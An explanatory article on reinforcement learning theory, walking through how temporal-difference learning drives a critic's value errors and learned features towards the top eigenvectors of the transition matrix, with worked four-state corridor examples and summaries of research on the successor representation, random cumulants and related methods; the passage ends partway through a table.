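# What Temporal-Difference Learning Writes into a Critic's Features: Transition Eigenvectors and Reward

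## What are a critic's features, and what are the eigenvectors of an environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to another state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many agents also contain a neural network, called the critic, that predicts how much reward is still to come. In an agent that runs mazes, a well-trained critic outputs a higher number near the exit than several turns away.

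The quantity a critic predicts has an exact definition. Rewards count for less the later they come: a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off is worth about 35% of an immediate one. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows its policy from there on. Since the future from s begins with a single step to some next state, values at neighbouring moments constrain each other. That constraint is the Bellman equation:

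V(s) = r(s) + γ × (the average of V over the states that may come next)

Here r(s) is the reward the agent expects for the step it takes from s. It helps to write the equation for all states at once. Let V and r be columns of numbers with one entry per state, and let P be the transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that one step under the policy leads from s to s′. Then

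V = r + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. The second form splits the problem in two. The reward appears only in r, and the way the agent moves appears only in (I − γP)⁻¹. Critics that score an action as well as a state obey the same algebra, with one row for each pair of state and action.

P depends on the policy as well as on the walls and doors. An agent that has learned to head for a goal moves differently from one that wanders, so it has a different P. The reward can therefore affect P by changing the policy, but for a fixed policy, P doesn't depend on the reward.

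A corridor of four states is small enough to work through by hand. The agent steps left or right with probability 1/2 each, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it was:

```
        to 1   to 2   to 3   to 4
from 1   1/2    1/2     0      0
from 2   1/2     0     1/2     0
from 3    0     1/2     0     1/2
from 4    0      0     1/2    1/2
```

Suppose every step that starts in state 4 earns a reward of 1 and all other steps earn 0. At γ = 0.9, the values of the four states are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97.

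### How temporal-difference learning trains a critic

An agent normally knows neither P nor r, so it cannot solve the equation and has to estimate V from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this one transition at a time. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small step size. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, and the whole bracket is the TD error.

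The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the idea with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip but gets stuck in traffic. After 25 minutes, the rest of the drive looks likely to take another 25, for a total of about 50. A Monte Carlo method, which learns only from final outcomes, cannot correct the first estimate until the driver is home. TD learning moves it from 30 towards 50 immediately, because it corrects each prediction towards the one that follows. This is called bootstrapping, and its drawback is that the target is partly a guess by the predictor being trained.

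In the corridor, bootstrapping spreads value estimates backward along the transitions. If all values start at zero and α = 0.1, the first rewarded step raises V(4) to 0.1. If the agent later steps from 3 to 4, the target for state 3 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and V(3) rises to 0.009. V(1) stays at zero until V(3) and then V(2) have become positive. So P affects the path the estimates take to their final values, as well as the final values themselves.

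A table with one entry per state is hopeless for a video game, and there a network computes the value instead. Its earlier layers turn the state into a list of numbers, the features φ(s), and its last layer adds these up with a set of weights w, the head. Stacking the features of all states into a matrix Φ, with one row per state and one column per feature, gives

V = Φw.

Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a two-part approximation: the step from features to value is linear, while the step from state to features can be as convoluted as the network allows. In older systems an engineer fixed Φ by hand and the agent learned only w. A deep critic learns both from the same error. With δ for the TD error after a step from s, one update does the following (α may differ between the two lines):

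- w moves by αδφ(s)
- φ(s) moves by αδw

The second line is an idealisation, because a real network can change φ(s) only through the weights of its earlier layers, which also affect the features of other states. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) makes the same simplification by treating Φ as a free table of numbers. It also leaves out sampling noise and the fact that agents visit some states more than others. Most theory about critics' features starts from a model like this.

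The target r + γV(s′) contains the critic's own output, so it too depends on Φ and w. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error would also adjust V(s′), pulling the later prediction towards the earlier one. TD learning instead treats the target as a fixed number and changes only the prediction at s. Programmers implement this with an operation called a stop-gradient, which Lyle and Rowland write as SG[·] around the target. Corrections therefore run backwards in time, from s′ to s. TD learning is called a "semi-gradient" method because its update is only part of a true gradient.

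Replacing Φ by ΦA and w by A⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every prediction the same but can make each individual feature look completely different. Theorems about critics therefore mostly concern the subspace spanned by the columns of Φ, which is the set of all patterns over the states that some head could read out. A critic may span a pattern exactly even if no single unit displays it, so anyone who inspects units one at a time could miss it.

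### The eigenvectors of the transition matrix

Take any list f of numbers, one per state, and multiply it by P. The entry of Pf at state s is the average of f over the states that may come next, or in other words the value f will have, on average, one step from now. For most patterns this averaging changes the shape. An eigenvector of P is a pattern v whose shape survives:

Pv = λv.

λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. One step of averaging multiplies the pattern by λ, so t steps multiply it by λᵗ. The table below lists the corridor's four eigenvectors, scaled to length 1. The second column belongs to a matrix that the next part introduces.

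| Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of (I − γP)⁻¹ at γ = 0.9 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.707 | 2.75 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.707 | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

The overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so flipping a whole row of the table changes nothing.

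The first row would be constant in any environment, because each row of P adds up to 1, so averaging a constant returns the same constant, with eigenvalue 1. A critic can use this pattern to get the general level of its predictions right. But the pattern assigns the same number to every state, so it carries no information about layout, and finding it in a critic doesn't show whether the critic contains a map.

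The second row falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, so it gives the agent's position. The remaining two rows change sign more often, and the last changes sign at every step. The entries are samples from cosine waves of increasing frequency.

The link between eigenvalue and smoothness is exact when the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often in one direction as in the other. For an eigenvector of such a chain, the average squared change over one step, divided by the eigenvector's average square, equals 2(1 − λ). The corridor's chain is reversible, and this ratio is 0 for its constant eigenvector, 0.59 for the second and 3.41 for the last. When λ is near 1, the eigenvector's value therefore hardly changes as the agent moves, and any such eigenvector other than the constant is a slow mode. If the chain is not reversible, eigenvalues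 can be complex and this relation has to be modified. The "top" eigenvectors are those whose eigenvalues have the largest real parts, so the constant comes first, followed by the slow modes.

Slow modes distinguish rooms for the same reason that heat moves slowly between them. If one corner of a room is warmed, the heat soon evens out within the room but takes far longer to reach the room next door, because it has to pass through the doorway. After a while, the only difference left is between the two rooms. Repeated multiplication by P does the same to any pattern over the states. Components that change rapidly from state to state have small eigenvalues and die out, while a pattern that is high in one room and low in the other persists, because nearly all of its averaging is between states with almost equal values.

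We can see this in the corridor by narrowing the passage in the middle. If a step between states 2 and 3 succeeds only one time in ten, and the agent otherwise stays put, then states 1 and 2 form one room and states 3 and 4 another. The slow mode becomes (0.52, 0.47, −0.47, −0.52), which is almost flat within each room and drops between them. Its eigenvalue rises from 0.707 to 0.952.

A bound from graph theory shows that a tight bottleneck forces a slow mode to exist. Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, quotes it in terms of the Cheeger constant, which measures how easily a graph can be split in two. For a random walk, each split of the states into two groups has a crossing frequency, which is how often, in the long run, an agent in the smaller group moves to the other on its next step. If h is the lowest crossing frequency of any split, the eigenvalue λ of the slowest non-constant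 eigenvector satisfies 1 − λ ≤ 2h. In the open corridor, h is 0.25 and 1 − λ is 0.293, below the limit of 0.5. With the narrow door, h falls to 0.025 and 1 − λ falls to 0.0475, just below the limit of 0.05.

Larger environments give the same result. In *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) plotted these patterns for a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The slowest non-constant patterns differed most between diagonally opposite corners, which are the furthest apart on foot, and faster patterns varied over shorter distances. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman computed the patterns for simulated enclosures as part of a theory of how the brain represents space. In a four-room enclosure, the first pattern after the constant had opposite signs in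 the left and right halves, with a steep change at the doorway. Dividing the enclosure where the sign changed, then repeating the procedure inside each half, recovered all four rooms. In a hairpin maze, the slow patterns were waves that followed the track around its bends.

So the relevant distance is travel time. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2006) points out that two states on opposite sides of a wall can be close on the floor plan even though the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. A slow mode can take very different values at those two states.

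### The successor representation

The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, which turned rewards into values above, is called the successor representation (SR). It equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The corridor's first row is (3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53), so an agent starting at the left end will spend more of its discounted future there than at the right end. The row's entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the total discounted time.

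Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the SR, arguing that a predictor should treat two states alike to the extent that similar states follow them. In 2005, Mahadevan proposed building every value function in an environment from "proto-value functions", which are smooth patterns computed from the connections between states without using rewards.

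P and the SR have the same eigenvectors, and the proof takes one line. If Pv = λv, then (I − γP)v = (1 − γλ)v, and inverting the matrix inverts the number:

(I − γP)⁻¹v = v / (1 − γλ).

This gives the second column of the corridor table. When the eigenvalues are real, the SR keeps their order but changes the gaps between them. At γ = 0.9, the SR eigenvalue is 2.75 for the slow mode and 0.61 for the jagged last pattern. With the narrow door, the slow mode's SR eigenvalue rises to 7.0. The SR therefore amplifies slow modes, and does so more strongly as γ approaches 1.

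Definitions of the SR vary slightly. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) start counting visits at the next state, so their SR is P(I − γP)⁻¹. The eigenvectors are the same, but the eigenvalues are λ/(1 − γλ).

Proto-value functions are closely related, but they are eigenvectors of a different matrix, the graph Laplacian. For states joined by two-way links, this matrix has each state's number of links on its diagonal and −1 for every link elsewhere. Its smoothest eigenvectors have the *smallest* eigenvalues, the reverse of the order for P. In the corridor, P is exactly I minus half the Laplacian, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. For a uniformly random policy in general, *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) gives a conversion that it credits to Stachenfeld and colleagues. An SR eigenvalue μ corresponds to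 an eigenvalue 1 − (1 − 1/μ)/γ of the normalised Laplacian, and multiplying each state's entry in the SR eigenvector by the square root of its number of links gives the Laplacian eigenvector, up to an arbitrary overall scale. Under a random walk, papers that refer to SR eigenvectors, proto-value functions or Laplacian eigenfunctions therefore mean nearly the same patterns.

An agent can also learn the SR by TD. Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) note in *Proto-Value Networks* that each column of the SR is the value function for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. The TD update rule is therefore the one above, with visits to that state in place of the reward. A signal that a predictor sums in this way is called a cumulant, and reward is one example.

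### Two ways to build the same critic

The corridor's reward in state 4 is a mixture of the four eigenvectors in amounts 0.50, −0.65, 0.50 and −0.27, so no pattern dominates. Multiplying each amount by the SR eigenvalue of its pattern gives the amounts in the value function, which are 5.0, −1.80, 0.50 and −0.17. The value function is therefore mostly a constant plus the slow mode, even though the reward is a spike in a single state.

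A critic could store this value function as a single feature equal to the function itself, (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97), with a head weight of 1. Bellemare and colleagues mention this "value-as-feature" solution, which fits perfectly, but they consider it trivial and unsatisfying. The critic could instead use two features, the constant and the slow mode, with head weights 5.0 and −1.80. Its predictions would then be 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, off by at most 0.36.

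If the reward moves to state 1 and the agent's policy stays the same, the two-feature critic only has to change the sign of one head weight, from −1.80 to 1.80. It can keep its features because they are topology features, which are determined by how states connect under the policy, regardless of the reward. The one-feature critic has to replace its feature with the mirror image, because that feature was specific to the reward.

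An observer cannot tell from good predictions alone which kind of critic they have. Some trace of slow modes in a working critic is not very surprising either. In a three-room grid of 1,260 states with one rewarded goal, Mahadevan approximated the optimal value function reasonably well with ten proto-value functions and fairly accurately with twenty. A network that reproduces such a function must have features from which its head can compute something close to that mixture of proto-value functions, but the features need not represent each one separately.

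Whether it does depends on how training shapes Φ. Lyle and Rowland give one reason to suspect that TD learning favours information about the transitions. Even when there is no reward, so the correct value is zero everywhere, a TD learner's value estimates pick up this information on their way to zero. But a critic's features are a different object from its value estimates and have a different update. Does TD training also write the top eigenvectors of P into the features, and if so, do those features reflect the environment more than the reward?

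## Why does the error of temporal-difference learning line up with the top eigenvectors?

The simplest critic stores one number per state in a table and has no features, so TD learning changes those numbers directly. Even in this case, the eigenvectors of P determine how the gap between the table and the true values closes.

### Each pattern fades at its own rate

Let V(t) be the table after training time t, while V on its own remains the true value function. If training updates all states equally often and in small steps, the TD rule changes the table on average at the rate

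dV(t)/dt = r + γPV(t) − V(t).

One unit of t stands for 1/α updates of every state, so at α = 0.1 it means ten updates each. The true values satisfy 0 = r + γPV − V. Subtracting this from the line above cancels the reward and leaves an equation for the error alone:

d(V(t) − V)/dt = −(I − γP)(V(t) − V).

Its solution is

V(t) − V = exp(−t(I − γP))(V(0) − V).

The exponential of a matrix looks forbidding, but on an eigenvector it acts as an ordinary number. If Pv = λv, it multiplies v by exp(−t(1 − γλ)). Suppose that every pattern over the states is a mixture of P's eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, and that the initial error contains them in amounts c₁, c₂, …. Then

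V(t) − V = c₁ exp(−t(1 − γλ₁)) v₁ + c₂ exp(−t(1 − γλ₂)) v₂ + …

Each component of the error decays independently, at rate 1 − γλ. The reward affects each component's initial size but not its decay rate. This rate is 1 divided by the component's SR eigenvalue, so TD learning takes longest to remove the components that the SR amplifies most.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the value estimates start at zero. The initial error is then the negative of the value function. The table below shows how much of each pattern is still missing at t = 5, after about 50 updates of every state at α = 0.1.

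| Eigenvalue of P | Decay rate | Fraction left at t = 5 | Amount in V | Amount still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.1 | 0.61 | 5.0 | 3.03 |
| 0.707 (slow mode) | 0.364 | 0.16 | −1.80 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| −0.707 | 1.636 | 0.0003 | −0.17 | −0.00005 |

At that point, the estimates for the four states are 0.20, 0.44, 1.03 and 2.26. They fall short of the true values by 1.33, 1.44, 1.59 and 1.71, which is nearly the same amount in every state. The constant component of the error made up 88% of the squared error at the start and now makes up 99%.

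A bottleneck makes the error along the slow mode decay more slowly. With the narrow door in the middle of the corridor, the decay rate falls from 0.364 to 0.143, and 49% of that error remains at t = 5, compared with 16% in the open corridor.

All of this concerns the error during training. The finished table holds V, whatever path it took. The error is what the table has not yet learned, so an error dominated by slow patterns means the table has fitted the fast ones first. At t = 5, the corridor's table has 84% of the correct difference between the two ends but only 39% of the correct average level. A half-trained table therefore contains too little of the top eigenvectors relative to the finished value function.

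*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) explains the same order through the size of the TD error. When the eigenvectors are at right angles, a value error of size c along one of them adds c²(1 − γλ)² to the squared TD error. In the corridor, a value error of size 1 in the constant adds 0.01, while the same error in the most jagged pattern adds 2.68. A table can therefore be badly wrong about the overall level of the values and still have small TD errors.

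They also checked the order on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's positions and velocities into a grid and ran tabular TD with α = 0.1 for a near-optimal policy. They compared the error along the 25 smoothest eigenvectors with the error along 25 jagged ones, which have negative eigenvalues. The smooth part of the error converged more slowly, as the formula predicts. The jagged part was also nonzero, because the value function has a sharp edge that smooth patterns alone cannot reproduce. A later section discusses whether deep agents also fit such jagged parts early.

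### One table finds the constant, several find more

The error behaves like the vector in the power method, a classical way to compute eigenvectors. The method starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by a matrix and rescales it. The component along the first eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, grows relative to the rest until it dominates. TD learning multiplies the error in the same way but never rescales it, so the error shrinks towards zero while its direction turns towards the first eigenvector.

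Lyle and Rowland turned this into two propositions. According to the first, the angle between the error of a single table and the first eigenvector tends to zero for every starting table except those whose error contains none of that eigenvector.

This result alone offers little support for finding a map, because the first eigenvector is constant across states. The other slow modes outlast the faster patterns, but their share of a single table's error also goes to zero eventually.

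The second proposition concerns K tables that learn the same value function from different starting points. Each table's error still turns towards the constant, but the subspace spanned by all K errors converges to the subspace spanned by the top K eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland measure the gap between two subspaces with the Grassmann distance, which combines the K angles between them and is zero only when the subspaces coincide.

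Two tables in the corridor show how a slow mode can survive in the span of the errors. Table A starts at zero everywhere, and table B starts at 1 in state 1 and at zero elsewhere. The true values have a constant component of 5.0, and A starts 5.0 short of it while B starts 4.5 short. Subtracting 0.9 times A's error from B's cancels the constant, which stays cancelled throughout training because the constant part of the error decays at the same rate in both tables. The slow mode makes up 71% of the squared size of the remainder at the start and 99.95% at t = 5. Together, the two errors therefore span the constant and, very nearly, the slow mode, although each error alone looks almost flat.

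The K tables have to start with different values, because otherwise their errors remain identical and span a single direction. Given suitable starting values, the limiting subspace doesn't depend on the reward. But it is a subspace of errors, so it can't be computed from the estimates without knowing V.

### Which eigenvectors count as the top ones?

The power method ranks eigenvalues by magnitude, ignoring their sign. Lyle and Rowland (2021) also rank them this way and assume that all the magnitudes differ. That assumption fails in the corridor, where the eigenvalues 0.707 and −0.707 have equal magnitude. TD learning still separates their two patterns, because the errors decay at different rates, 0.364 and 1.636. In the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) instead ranks the eigenvalues by value, which orders the components from slowest to fastest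 decay. An eigenvalue of −0.9 outranks one of 0.5 by magnitude, but at γ = 0.9 its component decays more than three times as fast.

The step size explains the discrepancy. *Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (Lee, Rakhsha and colleagues, 2024) studies value iteration, which computes V from a known P and r by repeatedly replacing the whole table with r + γPV. Each sweep multiplies an error component by γλ. The two corridor patterns have eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, so both shrink by a factor of 0.636 per sweep. If each sweep moves the table only a fraction α of the way to its new values, the factor becomes 1 − α + αγλ. At α = 0.1 this is 0.964 for the smooth pattern and 0.836 for the jagged one. The smooth pattern now shrinks more slowly because each step keeps part of the old table.

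When an eigenvalue is complex, its real part determines how fast the error decays, and its imaginary part makes the error oscillate as it shrinks. In a one-way loop of three states, all three eigenvalues have magnitude 1, so the power method would typically cycle without converging. Their real parts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the error of small-step TD still lines up with the constant eigenvector.

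### Monte Carlo learning and longer returns

Monte Carlo learning fits each estimate to complete observed returns, whose average is V. The averaged equation is dV(t)/dt = V − V(t), so every component of the error shrinks by the same factor, exp(−t). Because the error never changes direction, the path to the solution adds no information about the transitions, although the final value function still depends on P. The error of a TD learner changes direction because bootstrapping puts γPV(t) in the target, which applies P to the learner's current errors.

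Many agents use targets between these two extremes. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps, and Lyle and Rowland show that P is then replaced in the solution by a power of itself, which gives decay rates of 1 − (γλ)ⁿ. A λ-return averages n-step targets of every length, with geometrically falling weights. Its λ has nothing to do with eigenvalues, so call it κ here. Their solution for this case simplifies to a decay rate of (1 − γλ)/(1 − κγλ), where κ = 0 gives one-step TD and κ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. The corridor's rates are:

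| Target | Constant | Slow mode (0.707) | Eigenvalue 0 | Eigenvalue −0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Two-step | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Five-step | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| λ-return, κ = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Monte Carlo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Longer returns bring the rates closer together, so the error changes direction less before it vanishes. In the two-step row, the most jagged pattern lasts exactly as long as the slow mode. It changes sign at every step and changes back after two, so a two-step target doesn't separate it from a smooth pattern. For any even n, how long a pattern with a real eigenvalue lasts depends on the eigenvalue's magnitude, not its sign. With λ-returns, real eigenvalues are still ranked by value, sign included, for every κ below 1.

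### Putting the constant direction to use

The constant eigenvector is the only one an agent knows without learning anything about its environment, and several algorithms exploit this. The error along it decays at rate 1 − γ, which becomes very slow as γ approaches 1. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) identifies the same bottleneck in Q-learning, a TD method for learning the values of the best policy. Close to the solution, one component of the error decays at rate 1 − γ and all the others decay faster.

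As γ approaches 1, the constant part of the value function grows as well as becoming slower to learn. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes the value function at γ near 1 as a large constant plus an informative signal. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the corridor, the average value rises from 2.5 to 25, while the difference between the two ends rises only from 2.44 to 2.93. The paper describes a remedy called relative TD, which subtracts γ times the value of a fixed reference state from every target. This raises the constant's decay rate from 1 − γ to 1 and leaves the other rates unchanged, so the slow modes become the last to converge. Relative TD learns V minus a constant, which is enough for choosing actions because adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change which is best.

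Lee and colleagues go further and remove the top s eigenvectors from the calculation, adding their contribution back in closed form at each sweep. The error then shrinks by a factor of about γ|λₛ₊₁| per sweep instead of γ. Removing the constant eigenvector requires no estimation, but for s above 1 the algorithm first has to estimate the other eigenvectors from P.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Eigensubspace of Temporal-Difference Dynamics and How It Improves Value Approximation*, took the opposite approach and steered the error *towards* constant vectors. They first measured how the error changed during learning on FrozenLake, a grid game with 16 states and 4 actions, under a fixed policy with γ = 0.9, computing it against true values obtained by Monte Carlo. Under TD learning, the error approached the line of constant vectors before it went to zero, while under Monte Carlo learning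 it went straight to zero.

The Eigensubspace Regularized Critic (ERC) adds a penalty that pushes the value error onto that line of constant vectors sooner. A deep agent has no access to its true value error, so ERC uses the TD errors in a batch of experience instead. The constant vector closest to these TD errors has their mean in every entry, so ERC penalises their variance, which is the average squared difference from that mean. Using TD errors in place of value errors is sound for this one direction, because a TD error of c in every state implies a value error of c/(1 − γ) in every state.

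On FrozenLake, over ten trials, ERC's error reached the constant line sooner than plain TD's and was smaller at equal training time. He et al. then added the penalty to soft actor-critic, a widely used deep agent, and trained it on 26 simulated control tasks. After a million steps, the version with the penalty had the highest average return of the five algorithms compared on 20 of the 26 tasks. Its mean score was 761.6, against 653.4 for soft actor-critic without the penalty.

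The FrozenLake measurement supports the theory more directly than these scores do. A penalty on variance could help a deep critic simply by making its predictions steadier, and He and colleagues found that ERC reduced the variance of the value estimates. ERC also uses only the constant eigenvector and never estimates a slow mode, so its success is not evidence that a critic learns the layout of its environment.

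## When do the features themselves turn towards the top eigenvectors?

In a critic, TD learning changes the features Φ and the head w together. Let δ be the column of average TD errors, with one entry per state:

δ = r + γPΦw − Φw

With the same averaging as for the table, the updates to Φ and w become

dΦ/dt = αδwᵀ
dw/dt = βΦᵀδ

where α and β are the two learning rates. The product δwᵀ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, so each feature moves along the pattern δ by an amount proportional to its own head weight.

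The difficulty is that δ contains the product Φw, so the first equation contains Φwwᵀ and the second contains ΦᵀΦw. In the tabular case, each eigenvector of P had a fixed decay rate, but here the rate at which a pattern fades from Φ depends on w, which changes in response to Φ. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, describe the pair as a coupled non-linear system and point out that there is no general guarantee about how it behaves.

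Lyle and Rowland give an example of what can go wrong. When rewards are rare, predicting zero is nearly correct, and a critic can do this by shrinking its head weights, w. But w multiplies every feature update, so the features then stop changing, possibly before they have learned anything about the transitions.

### Many random heads that never learn

Lyle and Rowland avoid the coupling with two changes. They give the critic M heads on shared features, all predicting the same value function. They also set β to zero, so the heads keep their random starting weights and only the features learn.

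With heads w₁, …, w_M and α = 1, the feature updates add up to

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)ΦS + r(w₁ + … + w_M)ᵀ, where S = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_Mw_Mᵀ.

S has one row and one column per feature, and all the influence of the heads on the first term passes through it. Suppose that every head weight is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1/M. Then the entries of S behave as follows:

- A diagonal entry is a sum of M squared weights, each 1/M on average. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2/M.
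- An off-diagonal entry is a sum of M products of unrelated weights, each 0 on average. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/M.

Both variances vanish as M grows, so S tends to the identity matrix. With 20 heads, the diagonal entries typically miss 1 by about 0.32, and with 200 heads by about 0.10. If the reward is zero, what remains in the limit is

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ, and therefore Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ(0).

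Each feature now obeys the equation that governed the error of a single table, so the earlier result about K tables applies, and the span of the features converges to the span of the top K eigenvectors of P. This result describes Φ itself rather than an unobservable error. Lyle adds that similar results hold if the heads also learn, provided their learning rate shrinks suitably as their number grows.

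The infinite number of heads is mostly a convenience. With zero reward and frozen random heads, M only has to be at least K. S then has no zero eigenvalues, and certain combinations of the features follow the same equation at different speeds. The difference in speed doesn't change the subspace they end up in. If M is smaller than K, K − M independent combinations of the features never change.

The condition of zero reward is harder to do without. In the limit of many heads, the sum of the heads is a random vector ε whose entries have variance 1, and the features converge to

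Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹rεᵀ = Vεᵀ.

Every feature ends up as the value function multiplied by a random number. This is the corridor's reward-specific, one-feature critic repeated K times. The top eigenvectors describe only the part of Φ that has not yet disappeared. Lyle and Rowland also consider heads with variance 1 and a feature learning rate of 1/M. The heads' random effects on the features then average out and the reward term vanishes in the limit, so the features behave as if there were no reward.

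Neither version works as a critic, because M frozen heads that point in different directions cannot all output V from the same K features when M exceeds K. The final predictions, averaged over the heads, are in expectation K/M times the true values, or 5% of them with 10 features and 200 heads.

### The features align and vanish

With zero reward, every component of Φ decays, including the constant one, so the features approach zero while the subspace they span approaches the span of the top eigenvectors. Two features in the corridor show both effects. The first starts at 1 in state 1 and the second at 1 in state 4, with zeros elsewhere, and γ is 0.9.

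At t = 5, the subspace overlap between the features and the top two eigenvectors has risen from 0.68 to 0.9999. The first feature is (0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08) and the second is its mirror image, so each still varies clearly with the agent's position. At t = 20, the overlap is even closer to 1, but the first feature is (0.0341, 0.0340, 0.0337, 0.0335), and both features are almost flat and almost identical. A head could still recover the slow mode from their difference, but scaling that difference to length 1 would take weights of about 1,100 and −1,100.

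Subspace overlap is therefore a limited measure, because it counts a direction in full no matter how faint it has become. Tang and Munos cite these dynamics as an example where all the features can converge to the same direction, which they consider a poor representation.

Something similar happens in deep agents. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tracked it with feature rank, a measure that falls as the features lose independent directions or shrink to zero. Feature rank declined consistently only in games with sparse rewards. The decline was most pronounced in QR-DQN, an agent whose heads predict different quantiles of the future reward. One agent solved a variant of Pong only after recovering from such a collapse. These results fit the theorem's prediction but don't test its derivation, because the agents trained their heads.

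A trained head can make the collapse permanent. If Φ and w are both zero, δwᵀ and Φᵀδ are zero too, and a reward that arrives later changes neither Φ nor w. Lyle constructs a small network whose head is zero and whose hidden units output zero for every possible input, so gradient descent cannot move any of its weights. With frozen nonzero heads, a new reward immediately starts to move the features.

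### Random cumulants keep the features alive

One remedy is to give the heads something other than zero to predict. Lyle and Rowland assign each head its own random cumulant, which the agent draws once and then keeps. Suppose that each cumulant has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. As M grows, the reward term turns into a matrix Z of independent normal numbers, and

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Z.

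The features now converge to (I − γP)⁻¹Z, the SR times Z. Each feature becomes the value function of a random reward, so it doesn't vanish even if the environment never gives a reward.

The singular vectors of the SR describe the shape of the limiting features. Every matrix maps a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor called a singular value. The output directions are its left singular vectors. A reward with independent entries is equally strong in all input directions on average, so after multiplication by the SR it is strongest along the output directions with the largest singular values. The limiting features have variance σ² along the left singular vector with singular value σ. Lyle and Rowland call these vectors resolvent singular basis functions, "resolvent" being another name for (I − γP)⁻¹.

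When P is symmetric, as in the corridor, they are simply the eigenvectors of P. The variances along the corridor's four patterns are 100, 7.6, 1 and 0.37, so the constant accounts for about 92% of the total and the slow mode for 7%. They come apart when P is asymmetric. Take two states, where the agent always moves from the first to the second and then stays there. At γ = 0.9, the rows of the SR are (1, 9) and (0, 10), which gives:

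| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of P | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Left singular vectors of the SR | (0.67, 0.74) | (0.74, −0.67) |

The first singular vector is not quite constant, and the second differs considerably from its counterpart.

Eigenvectors still govern the approach to this limit. Writing Φ∞ for the limit, the solution is

Φ(t) − Φ∞ = exp(−t(I − γP))(Φ(0) − Φ∞),

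so the features' remaining distance from Φ∞ turns towards the top K eigenvectors of P, as a table's error does. Random cumulants therefore lead to an endpoint described by singular vectors along a path described by eigenvectors.

Lyle and Rowland separately justify the endpoint by proving that, if the reward is unknown and its entries are independent normal draws, the top K left singular vectors of the SR span a K-dimensional subspace with the lowest possible expected squared error in approximating the value function. K random features are biased towards that subspace but do not span it exactly, and Lyle notes that the limit also contains some of the lower eigenvectors.

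Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many random cumulants are enough when Monte Carlo returns are the targets. Their bound on the distance between the learned subspace and the top singular vectors shrinks as the number of cumulants grows beyond the number of features. Getting the bound below 0.1 requires at least a hundred more cumulants than features. The bound is tighter when a clear gap separates the last wanted singular value from the next.

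They also trained five features by TD in a four-room grid, using various kinds of random cumulant, and compared them with the top eigenvectors. Plain normal cumulants, the kind in the theorem, gave the largest error at every number of cumulants. Orthogonal cumulants gave the smallest error once there were enough of them. So the kind of randomness matters with a finite number of heads, even though many of its details don't affect the limit theorem.

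### Several policies or several discounts

Agents often have heads for other prediction tasks as well. The same derivation covers two more of them, predicting values under several policies and predicting values at several discount factors. Lyle and Rowland's results for frozen heads, in the limit of many heads, are:

| What the heads predict | Limit of Φ without reward | Limit of Φ with reward | Φ − Φ∞ turns towards the top eigenvectors of |
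|---|---|---|---|
| One value function, repeated | 0 | SR × rεᵀ | P |
| Random cumulants | SR × Z | SR × Z | P |
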